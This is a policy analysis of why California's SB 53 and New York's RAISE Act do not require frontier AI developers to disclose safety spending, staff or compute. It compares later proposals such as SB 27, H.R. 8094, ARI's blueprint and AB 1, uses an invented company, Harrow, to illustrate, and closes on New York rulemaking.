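It is documented that the bill built on voluntary practice. We can infer fairly safely that this is why it omits safety budgets, headcount and compute.

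Existing company practice can't fully explain the omission, because the legislators did not limit themselves to what companies already did. The July amendments would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, although the committee called the AI auditing industry "nascent" and delayed the requirement so that the industry could grow. The committee could also have required resource figures from a later date, giving companies time to set up the accounts.

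### The working group's five areas

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, from Governor Newsom's working group, gave the bill's drafters a list of areas where developers were unusually secretive and the case for openness was clear. The report relied heavily on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The last column of the table is an interpretation.

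| Area | What the group wanted the public to know | Average score in the index | Closest thing to safety resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | How developers get their training data, for example by crawling the web, buying licenses or paying people | 32% | Whether people were paid to produce data |
| Safety practices | The risks, the safeguards, and how the two relate | 47% for risks, 31% for safeguards | None |
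| Security practices | How developers stop insiders and outsiders from stealing unreleased model weights | Not given | None |
| Testing before release | What the developer and outside evaluators tested, and how rigorously | Not given | How much time and access evaluators had, and whether the developer paid them |
| Downstream impact | How people use the models across the economy | 15% | None |

None of the five areas covers resources. The closest item is the time and access given to outside evaluators, which SB 53's July text covered in more detail than the enacted law does.

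The list clearly influenced the bill. According to the sponsors' letter, some parts of the safety protocol "directly mirror" the report's recommendations, and others mirror parts of the transparency index. If the group had named safety staffing as a sixth area, the sponsors would probably have had to include it or explain its absence.

But the group called its areas "key" and did not present the list as complete. The legislature did not adopt the whole list either, since SB 53 does not require frameworks or transparency reports to cover data acquisition or downstream impact. Legislators who dropped those areas could also have added others.

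Some of the group's reasoning would even support including resources in the disclosures. The group argues in its report that disclosure can reveal why companies make their decisions and what those decisions cost. It also points out, in response to the complaint that reporting slows innovation, that companies already produce much of the information for internal use. This is certainly true of payroll. Harrow, the invented company from earlier sections, knows what it pays its 12 biological weapons testers, although it may never have added up the computing power they use.

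### A bill that developers could accept

SB 53's sponsors wanted a bill that would become law. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 over its scope, and supporters presented SB 53 as a "low-burden" alternative. The committee called it "light-touch" in July and "very light-touch" in September, after the amendments. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, announced on 7 July 2025, shows what one relatively willing developer would accept. It appeared a day before Senator Wiener's transparency amendments to SB 53, and the committee cited it when adding a $100 million revenue threshold.

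Under Anthropic's proposal, a covered company would:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks;
- name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for that framework;
- publish a system card with each new model, summarizing its tests, results and safeguards;
- certify that it was following the framework.

The proposal went further than SB 53 by calling for a named officer and a certification, but the contents it listed did not include safety spending, staff or compute. It used spending figures only to decide which companies to cover. It suggested a threshold based partly on computing cost and on research and development (R&D) spending, and said that start-ups below a revenue or R&D threshold should be exempt. A company near the R&D threshold would have to add up its R&D budget, but would not have to disclose how much of it went to safety.

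Anthropic also wanted companies to be able to redact "confidential business information" as well as trade secrets. A company could probably have used that wording to withhold its safety budget even if the law had required disclosure.

Other developers opposed even a reporting bill because they saw it as the first step toward much heavier regulation, according to *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025). OpenAI warned legislators against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that seemed simple but that critics blame for years of lawsuits over new buildings.

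The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked the committee to drop the separate transparency report and rely on existing model cards with a "high-level summary" of evaluations. They objected to describing safety procedures in detail, and compared publishing security practices to a bank posting the layout of its security cameras online. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, argued that so much documentation would divert time and resources from addressing "actual, demonstrable harms".

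The letters show pressure to keep the bill narrow, and a sponsor who read them had little reason to add another item. But in the statements described here, no sponsor gives that pressure as the reason for leaving out safety budgets, headcount and compute.

There is some evidence that the sponsors could have asked for more. The September cuts did not end the business groups' opposition, and a staffing figure would take much less writing than a framework covering ten subjects. The greater risk was probably losing the support of Anthropic, which backed SB 53 on the grounds that it formalized existing practice. Anthropic could not have said that about disclosing a safety budget in 2025. It has since published an estimate of its safety compute, so it would now find it harder to object to a requirement to report it.

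### Trade secrets

Financial figures can be commercially sensitive, and the first version of the RAISE Act listed "financial" information among possible trade secrets. In California, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked in July that companies also be allowed to redact other confidential or proprietary information. In September they told the committee that not requiring such information at all would be better than making companies justify each redaction. Their letters were about other disclosures, so it is an inference that the same objection applies to safety resources.

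How much a rival could learn depends on how the figures are reported. Suppose Harrow reports that safety used 2 million chip-hours last year, and that this was 2% of its compute. Competitors could then calculate that Harrow used 100 million chip-hours in total, which they would like to know and could not work out from the percentage alone. Staff numbers for each team might show which dangers the company was most worried about, or that it was struggling to hire biologists.

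The usual reply is that SB 53 already lets companies redact trade secrets. But the Chamber of Progress told the committee that even describing and justifying a redaction, as the bill requires, could expose "business-sensitive strategies". This is hard to believe of a line that reads "safety headcount, withheld as a trade secret". The more serious problem is that every company might redact the number, leaving readers with no figures, though they would at least know which companies had refused to publish it.

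*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* offers two other answers. Companies lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and they can give more sensitive information to the government in confidence, provided the government keeps it secure. Leading developers may already know something about each other's safety headcount, since they hire from one another. SB 53 already uses confidential reporting for its summaries of risk from internal use.

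Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to require percentages rather than amounts, or to have developers send some figures only to the state, but it does not explain why the law requires no figures at all.

### Spending may say little about risk

The laws may leave out safety budgets because a developer can spend a great deal on safety and still release a dangerous model. This argument appears in neither of the two committee analyses, so it is an inference, but it fits the working group's view that disclosure should be "purposeful, actionable, and outcome-focused".

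The group's main historical example also concerned results. Tobacco companies publicly cast doubt on the evidence that smoking was harmful, even though their own research had confirmed it. The committee drew on the same history to explain why SB 53 requires transparency reports. A legislator who learns from that history will ask AI companies for their test results, but may not think to ask how much they spent on testing.

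According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, tobacco companies supported research organizations that called for more studies, which made the science look less settled than it was. Someone who compared the companies by their research budgets could have mistaken that spending for a sign of responsibility.

This is a strong argument against ranking companies by how much they spend, but a weaker one against disclosing the figures. SB 53 already requires companies to disclose a lot of information that isn't about outcomes, such as descriptions of their internal governance, which don't show that a model is safe. Albergotti reports that a policy analyst writing for the Chamber of Progress complained that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm".

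Spending figures would also help with a problem that Anthropic raised in its letter to the committee. It wrote that without SB 53, competition could give companies more reason to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs. A framework can expose a company that drops a test it promised to run, but may not expose one that keeps the test and assigns fewer people to it. A staffing figure would show that cut and give outsiders good reason to ask about it, even if none of them could say how many testers are enough.

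### Nobody agrees on what counts as safety work

A law that requires companies to disclose a safety budget has to define safety or let each company define it. This reason is also inferred, because the analyses and letters do not discuss the problem. Legislators did worry about measurement elsewhere in the bill. The July text would have let the Attorney General redefine which companies counted as large developers, but the office would have had to aim for definitions that outsiders could verify. A safety budget drawn from a company's internal records would not easily meet that standard.

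*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) is the closest published work, though it addresses a related question. It proposes rules for adding up the cost and computing power used to develop a model, for laws that apply above a threshold. Under these rules, developers would count nearly everything, including failed attempts and the training of other models that helped produce the final one.

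Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model from the same company, from which V3 had partly learned.

Casper and colleagues would exempt work that a company does only to reduce risks to society, so that a threshold does not discourage it. Their examples are removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. Applying the exemption requires separating safety work from other work. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clean division, and that some companies present work on capabilities as safety work, which is called "safetywashing".

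If a law combined this exemption with a resource report, a company would have two reasons to stretch the definition of safety. Calling a project "safety" would lower the total that counts toward the threshold and raise the reported safety share.

Harrow can illustrate how much the definition matters. Suppose it used 100 million chip-hours last year, including these:

| Work | Chip-hours | Safety share if Harrow counts this row and those above it |
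|---|---|---|
| Testing models for catastrophic abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon | 0.8 million | 0.8% |
| Research on detecting models that deceive their developer | 1.2 million | 2% |
| Training models to refuse harmful requests of all kinds | 1 million | 3% |
| Running a second model to screen customers' requests | 3 million | 6% |
| Training models to follow instructions more reliably | 6 million | 12% |

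Harrow could honestly report 2% if it counted only work aimed specifically at catastrophic risk. It could also report 12%, but that figure includes instruction training (the last row), which would fail the test Casper and colleagues propose because it makes a model easier to sell as well as safer.

The share also depends on the total used. If serving customers took half of Harrow's compute, R&D took the other 50 million chip-hours, and the 2 million in the first two rows would be 4% of that. Adding refusal training and instruction training, which are also part of R&D, would bring the share to 18%. Each of these percentages is correct, and Harrow's activities are the same in every case.

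Suppose a rival of the same size reports 5%, counting only the kinds of work in the first two rows. The rival uses 5 million chip-hours on that work, compared with Harrow's 2 million, but it looks careless because Harrow reports 12%.

Counting safety staff is no easier. Engineers who protect model weights from theft do one of the ten things that SB 53 requires frameworks to describe, but Harrow would employ many of them anyway to protect its most valuable property. Casper and colleagues leave human labor out of their definition of development, so their rules can't be used to decide who belongs in a safety headcount. Their definition also leaves out operations, so it probably excludes the screening in the fourth row.

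Another difficulty is that company-wide measures may not separate a large company's AI work from its other businesses. The working group gave this warning when discussing which companies a law should cover, and the Chamber of Commerce quoted it in its September letter. The same problem applies to budgets. Google's AI safety spending would look tiny as a share of its total spending because it also runs a search engine and sells phones.

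These problems would make a single required percentage a poor measure, but they do not rule out disclosure. SB 53 already requires developers to summarize "the extent" to which outside evaluators took part, without specifying a unit. For development costs, Casper and colleagues suggest an itemized report that auditors can check, in which the company explains its estimates and justifies what it left out. If Harrow published all five rows and its total, readers could choose their own definition and apply the same one to its rival.

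But a detailed breakdown would bring back the trade-secret problem. From those five rows, a competitor could learn roughly how much Harrow spends on screening customers' requests and how much training its models need to follow instructions. Harrow would have a better case for redacting the table than for redacting a single percentage.

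## Which proposals would add spending, staffing or compute to the reports?

SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would make the largest developers publish how much of their computing power goes to reducing risk. It is the only bill described here that would add safety compute to developers' public reports. Other proposals would require related figures, such as the compute used to train one model or the share of AI agents' work that people check. A few would set a minimum for safety spending, which a company could meet without publishing what it spends. None of the reporting duties described below covers a safety budget in dollars or the number of safety staff.

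### SB 27's monthly reports

Under the proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act, large frontier developers would publish "monthly reports, subject to independent verification", according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The reports would show how each company divides its compute among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. SB 53's closest equivalent, the summary of risk from internal use, is quarterly and confidential, and the law has no systematic way to verify what companies publish.

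The percentage of compute that a developer uses for risk mitigation could fall from one month to the next even if the amount stayed the same. Suppose Harrow, the invented company from earlier sections, uses 8 million chip-hours in February and gives 240,000 of them to risk mitigation, which is 3%. In March it starts a big training run and uses 12 million chip-hours. If risk mitigation still gets 240,000, its share falls to 2%. Someone who saw only the percentages might think Harrow had cut its safety work. Publishing the amounts would prevent that mistake, but it would also reveal to competitors how much compute Harrow has.

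The three categories also overlap. Much safety work is also R&D or part of serving customers, so Harrow's safety share would still depend on how it defines safety. An independent verifier can check whether Harrow's logs match a definition, but the bill or the state would have to supply one that every company uses.

SB 27 would regulate spending as well as disclosure. It would cap the compute used to build more capable systems. OES could also set compute limits, require a minimum share for risk mitigation, and delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research. Before doing any of this, OES would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists "minimums to spend on safety and security" among the bill's main provisions (Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*).

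The reports would help OES use those powers sensibly. If OES set a 5% minimum without knowing how much compute companies already used for safety, the rule might change nothing, or it might force a company to triple its safety compute in a month. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs and that OES would adjust the caps every quarter. OES would then have three monthly reports from each company between adjustments. But a minimum would give companies a stronger reason to relabel other work as safety.

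The sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. The Secure AI Project also sponsored SB 53, but did not ask for resource figures in its 2025 letter on that bill. Anthropic's 6% estimate may have made the new request easier, since it showed that a developer could produce such a number.

Most of the early reactions to SB 27 that Mowshowitz collected were favorable, including several from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz also endorses the bill, but would not have done so a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. The commentator roon had mixed feelings because the bill would cap the fraction of compute that companies can use for certain work. Someone could object to the caps and still support the reports. If legislators narrowed SB 27 as they narrowed SB 53, they could drop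 the caps and keep the disclosure.

The legislature has not yet considered the bill. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027.

### Calls to spend a set share on safety

The best-known call by scientists for spending a fixed share on safety came before all of these bills. In a 2024 *Science* article, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues urged large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use.

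Companies could have agreed to this spending request without disclosing what they spent, but outsiders would need budget figures to know whether a company had reached a third. Anthropic's estimate can't be used to check this because it measures compute, and the scientists asked for a share of the budget.

Safety's share of compute can differ a lot from its share of the R&D budget. Suppose Harrow spends $300 million a year on R&D, with $200 million going to chips and $100 million to salaries. Safety work gets 6% of the chips, worth $12 million, and 30% of the salaries, or $30 million. It therefore gets 6% of the compute but 14% of the budget. A gap in this direction is plausible for real companies too, because safety research needs relatively little compute.

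The AI Futures Project's plan would require developers to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety and to publish the resulting work. Readers could judge that work directly, but they would know only that the share met the minimum. European rules similarly require companies that signed the EU's code of practice to give their risk management teams appropriate resources, though the companies don't have to publish the amounts.

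### Compute figures for a single model

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), a bill in Congress, would require developers to disclose information about compute that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced it on 26 March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, developers would publish information on "the computing power used to train and run the model." The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would write the detailed rules.

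A developer would also have to describe:

- where its training data came from, how it collected the data, and how it governs their use;
- the model's intended uses, limitations and risks, and how the developer monitors and responds to incidents;
- how the model performed in internal or outside evaluations;
- the safeguards for sensitive uses such as healthcare and national security.

The bill would cover more models than the state laws do. It defines a foundation model as having at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). A developer is covered if its model took more than 10^26 operations to train, has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or poses significant risks to security, civil rights or public health. A Claude model with more than 10 million monthly users would qualify even if it took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The bill exempts fully open-source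 models.

A published operation count would help enforce the state laws. It could show whether all three OpenAI models in the Midas Project's allegation are frontier models, provided the FTC asked for a number precise enough to compare with the 10^26 threshold.

Readers would learn almost nothing about safety from the same count. Harrow's figure of 1.1 × 10^26 operations includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but not as a separate item. Testing the finished model for dangerous abilities might not be included in either the training figure or the running figure. A rival that did five times as much safety testing as Harrow could publish identical numbers.

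Beyer said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) that the public could learn something about how companies train and test their models, but "we don't want them giving away their secret sauce." The bill's supporters include Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticized SB 53 as too weak for a federal standard, and the entertainment union SAG-AFTRA.

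Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, said the bill seemed to be more about creating new ways to sue AI companies than about transparency. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, said companies might welcome a federal standard but be wary of leaving the rules to an agency that critics accuse of politicization. Neither reported objection concerns the compute item.

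The bill creates no new penalties. Violating it would count as a violation of the FTC Act, so the FTC would use its existing powers. The bill is before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and Alston & Bird thinks Congress is unlikely to pass it unchanged. On 19 November, Beyer, Jacobs and Representative Maloy published an outline for broader legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

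Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a Senate disclosure bill on 24 September. It too would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026).

### What the 2023 executive order collected

The federal government briefly required reports on compute before any of these bills existed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The companies had to report their training activities, how they protected the model weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

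The second set required anyone with a computing cluster able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second to report its location and computing power. SB 1047 later used the same figure to define a cluster. In September 2024 the department proposed making companies report every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

None of this showed how much compute went to safety, but it did supply the total, which a percentage leaves out. A cluster at the threshold has about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and it can provide at most 876 million chip-hours a year. If a company that ran only this cluster reported that 3% of its compute went to risk mitigation, the government could calculate that safety got at most about 26 million chip-hours. SB 27's percentages alone wouldn't allow that calculation.

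The executive order required companies to report these figures to the government, so the public could not have used them to judge a company even while the order was in force.

### ARI's confidential quarterly filings

AI companies increasingly use AI to do their own research, and outsiders have little systematic information about how far this has gone. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the evidence depends on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. It adds that the first transparency laws do not focus on signs of progress in automating AI research.

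ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, would address this with quarterly filings. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported the plan in October. ARI modeled it on the quarterly reports that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and on the short notices they file after important events. (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, had already looked at using securities filings themselves for AI disclosures.)

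The plan would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would sort its automated research into four broad categories, including one for safety, evaluation and oversight, and report "the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each category". If automation changed materially between reports, the developer would have four business days to file a notice.

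ARI prefers figures that someone can audit. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI's work was worth, but only as a supplement.

The compute figure is similar to the share of compute used for safety, but not the same. Suppose Harrow uses 50 million chip-hours for R&D in a year, including 2 million for safety, and AI agents working on their own use 1.5 million of those 2 million. On one reading of ARI's wording, Harrow would report 75%, the agents' share of its safety compute. On another, it would report 3%, the agents' safety work as a share of all R&D compute. Neither percentage credits Harrow for the half-million chip-hours its human safety researchers used, so a company whose people did most of the safety work could appear to do very little.

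ARI would leave details like this to the regulator, which could fix the problem by asking for the total compute in each category as well as the autonomous part.

The filings would also cover human oversight, which is the closest any of these proposals comes to staffing. A developer would tell the government how much of its agents' work people review, for example "the share of autonomous outputs examined by a human". It would also report a judgment rather than a count: whether the people supervising a system have "sufficient information and resources to verify the system's safety".

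The review rate could reveal a staffing cut that a framework would not show. Suppose Harrow's agents make 40,000 changes to its code each week, and 20 reviewers check 100 changes each. They examine 2,000 changes, or 5%. A year later, the agents make 80,000 changes a week and Harrow has only 10 reviewers. Working at the same pace, they examine 1,000 changes, or 1.25%. Harrow could hide the drop by telling each remaining reviewer to skim four times as many changes. ARI anticipates this in its test of meaningful oversight, which covers whether people can still assess each action properly given the volume and speed of the AI's output.

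Most of this would stay confidential and be exempt from the federal public records law. ARI would require public summaries only for the safety, evaluation and oversight category, arguing that this information is less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the rest. If ARI is right, trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold how a company divides its capabilities research than to withhold the share it devotes to safety.

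ARI's plan would penalize companies for knowingly filing false figures, but not for mistakes they find and correct in good faith or for accurate but unflattering figures. These protections partly address the concern that would lead a cautious lawyer to advise a company against publishing any number under SB 53, and the plan would also require companies to report one. It remains a proposal from an advocacy group, and its requirements would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed them.

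### Bills that build on SB 53

Several other bills would strengthen the existing kind of reporting. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would apply much of the state laws' approach nationally. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe three of its duties, all concerning models that companies use internally:

- a developer's public framework must describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model internally;
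- it must periodically send the Department of Commerce "a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks" from internal use;
- it must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including whether internal use was involved.

A developer could meet all three duties without reporting its safety resources. The act also has parts that go well beyond transparency, so a resource item could appear elsewhere in it. The same article describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026. That bill would require reports on an internal model that, unprompted, has shown it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The report would cover what the model can do, and a company could file it without having assigned anyone to watch the model.

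Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on the same day as SB 27. According to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would place state-assigned evaluators inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI R&D. The summary also describes risk assessments before internal use and release, a 24-hour deadline for incident reports, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It lists no duty to report safety spending, staff or compute.

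The spending test would require a company near the $100 million threshold to add up its R&D budget, but only to determine whether the bill's strictest duties apply. Harrow's $300 million would put it well over the threshold. The state would learn that Harrow spends more than $100 million on R&D, but not how much of that pays for safety.

An evaluator working inside a company could still learn a good deal about its resources. Someone who spent months at Harrow would probably notice if four people were doing the biological weapons tests that 12 had done before. The bill would also let OES issue emergency orders to disclose information relevant to a critical safety incident. If an agent escaped, OES might argue that the number of people monitoring it was relevant. Both routes would depend on an evaluator or official deciding to ask, and neither would regularly give the public a figure to compare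 across companies.

Mowshowitz reports that AB 1 would also lower the size threshold for models to 10^25 operations. The lower threshold would have covered Harrow's original model, at 8 × 10^25, before the extra training that took it past 10^26. It would also have covered many of the Claude models that Anthropic trained below the present threshold. If AB 1 lowered the threshold and SB 27 did not, California could end up with safety reports on more models than the compute reports covered.

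Other bills in the December package take a different approach, such as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

Illinois has already enacted a law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027 and which Chip Dispatch described as similar to New York's. ARI counts three states with "frontier safety framework statutes", presumably California, New York and Illinois. That label suggests SB 315 deals with procedures, like the other two laws. The label doesn't rule out a requirement to disclose resources, but a duty to publish safety budgets would have been a striking departure from the California and New York laws.

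### The case for requiring less

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports faster innovation, wants companies to publish much more about how they automate research, mostly voluntarily. It sets out this position in the report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 6 August 2026) and in the article based on it. The report responded to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research.

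The institute wants public information in five areas: the science of AI progress, how well AI performs particular research tasks, how far each company has automated its research, how companies manage the risks, and the documents describing how they want their models to behave. It relies on persuasion to get the wider technical and company information published. It says employees should press their managers to publish, and industry bodies should restore the openness of earlier years, when OpenAI, for example, described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020.

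Fist and colleagues "do not recommend legal mandates requiring disclosure of this information." They argue that public disclosure laws should concentrate on risk management, and that Congress should cover companies' risk practices, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents on model behavior.

They do not base this on trade secrets. They call the commercial and geopolitical concerns "manageable", because leading companies in the US and China probably already know most of the industry-wide technical figures. They also think the public interest in knowing what individual companies are automating outweighs commercial sensitivity. Their reluctance seems to come from the tests they apply to any policy, though this is an inference. A measure should impose little burden even if the feared risks never arrive, and should not create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

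Voluntary disclosure has some merit, because a law has to fix its categories and the definition of safety compute is unsettled. Anthropic could choose which week to measure, exclude its safety classifiers and explain why. If other companies tried different methods, regulators might learn which figures were informative before requiring any. A bad legal definition could last for years and lead companies to rearrange their accounts around it. The institute is also unsure that slowing AI research would do more good than harm, so it has less reason than SB 27's sponsors to want the figures that would support a limit.

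Under a voluntary approach, the companies with the most to hide can stay silent. A developer that gives safety 1% of its compute has little reason to disclose the number, and outsiders can't tell whether it is withholding the number or hasn't calculated it. Fist and colleagues themselves observe that companies disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all.

It is also unclear whether they would make disclosure of safety compute mandatory or voluntary. It shows how a company divides its research, which they would leave voluntary, but it also shows how the company manages risk. A narrow duty to report only the compute spent on reducing catastrophic risk might fit within the mandates they accept.

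Their other recommendations make such figures more useful. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models, to write guidelines on "appropriate resource allocation" between capabilities research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. They also want the government to encourage companies to move people and chips away from the riskiest research if automated research passes a danger threshold. IFP proposes moving them to safety work or to putting existing AI to use.

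Suppose CAISI's guidelines recommended that safety get 10% of R&D compute and Harrow gave it 4%. Without a report from Harrow, nobody outside the company would know about the gap or be able to measure any later shift in resources. The institute's proposal to station CAISI staff inside the companies would partly address this. Those staff would see major research projects and how each company handles risk, and might also see compute records. The government would know more than it does now, but the public would still depend on what companies chose to publish.

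### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What developers would report or spend | Who would receive it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 27 (California) | Monthly split of compute between risk mitigation, R&D and customers; possibly a minimum share for risk mitigation | The public, with independent verification | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
| Scientists' call in *Science* | At least a third of AI R&D budgets spent on safety and ethical use | No report requested | Voluntary request, 2024 |
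| AI Futures Project | A minimum share of compute for safety; most of the code and outputs it produces | The public | Proposal |
| H.R. 8094 (US House) | Compute used to train and run each covered model | The public | In committee |
| Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford bill (US Senate) | Disclosures by certain AI companies, enforced by the FTC | Set by the bill | Announced 24 September 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Training activities above 10^26 operations; computing power of large clusters | Department of Commerce | Revoked January 2025 |
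| ARI blueprint | Share of compute used for autonomous research; share of its outputs that people review | Federal regulator; public summaries for the safety category | Proposal, October 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Summaries of risk from internal use; incidents within 72 hours | Department of Commerce for the summaries | Introduced July 2026 |
| AB 1 (California) | Risk assessments and faster incident reports, with evaluators inside large developers | State government for the incident reports | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
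| SB 315 (Illinois) | A safety framework | The public | Enacted; starts in 2027 |
| Institute for Progress | Risk practices, incidents and documents on model behavior by law; most other information by choice | The public and, for some items, the government | Proposal, August 2026 |

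## How could a spending item be added to California or New York law?

New York's DIGIT could try to require figures for safety budgets, headcount or compute through a regulation, while California would need a new statute. Courts would probably accept a duty to report plain figures more readily than a duty to explain or rate risks, but Congress could override either.

### New York's power to add reports

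Section 1429 of the amended RAISE Act authorizes DIGIT to adopt rules that implement the act. It also lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency. The New York State Senate's text gives three examples: providing information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office.

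Supporters of a spending rule could rely on the words "including but not limited to", which introduce the examples. They could also cite the legislature's findings. In one, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", and a headcount fits that description better than most of what a framework contains. In another, it expects developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Suppose Harrow, the invented company from earlier sections, has a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. It is hard to judge whether Harrow's care is proportional to that danger without knowing whether 12 people or four are working to reduce it.

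A developer would answer that courts often read a general phrase in light of the examples beside it, and none of these examples concerns money, staff or chips. It could also cite Governor Hochul's memo on signing the original act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and explains that the amendments addressed this by aligning the act with California's. A rule that went well beyond California's law would undo some of that alignment.

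The memo also supports the opposing argument. In the passage reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul wrote that the new office would receive reports and "help facilitate transparency and safety", which is close to the wording of section 1429. New York's law also never fully aligned with California's. Pozza and colleagues call some of its other provisions "a marked departure" from California's.

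Another difficulty is that DIGIT may "adopt" rules to implement the act but may only "consider" additional reports. A developer could argue that the office can study a new duty and recommend it to the legislature, but can't impose it. That reading seems strained, since an office needs no legal authority to consider an idea and the sentence is in a section headed "Rulemaking authority".

New York's courts also stop agencies from making policy that belongs to the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's limits on smoking in public places, partly because the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. DIGIT would be in a better position because the act expressly contemplates extra reports, and there is no sign that legislators debated safety spending and rejected it. But weighing public knowledge against trade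 secrets is arguably a policy choice, so a court could still strike down a spending requirement.

The easiest rule for DIGIT to defend would be a modest one, such as asking how many people carry out each part of the framework. DIGIT could say that this figure helps it judge the governance practices the act already requires developers to describe. A demand for the whole safety budget would be less closely tied to the act's text.

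### The disclosure statement as a shortcut

Large frontier developers file a statement that mostly covers ownership and contacts. Section 1428 requires this statement to contain "all the information required by the office". Read literally, this would let DIGIT add a line for safety headcount to the form.

A court might read the section more narrowly and limit the office to information that identifies the developer or gives the state a contact, because everything the section lists does one or the other. The statement is also a poor place to report spending, because developers renew it only every two years and the office only has to publish the list of companies that filed.

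A developer must renew early if there is a "material change" to the information it reported. If Harrow had reported 12 biological weapons testers and then cut the team to four, it would probably have to file again. No other provision in either state's law would require a company to report a staffing cut when it happened, unless the company had committed to that staffing in its framework.

### What DIGIT would have to do

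New York's State Administrative Procedure Act sets the steps for a new rule. DIGIT, as part of the Department of Financial Services, would publish the proposal in the State Register with a statement of the rule's likely costs and benefits, then take public comments for at least 60 days. If it changed the proposal substantially, it would publish the revision and take comments for another 45 days. It would then adopt the final rule and publish a notice. A developer could challenge the rule in state court.

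A rule proposed in February 2027 could therefore be final by late spring, but a disputed one would take longer. When the same department tightened its cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, it published the proposal in November 2022, revised it in June 2023 and adopted it in November 2023.

DIGIT probably couldn't avoid these steps by changing the disclosure form. New York exempts forms from rulemaking only if they have no legal effect of their own, and a new question would have one because a false answer would carry a penalty of $1,000 a day.

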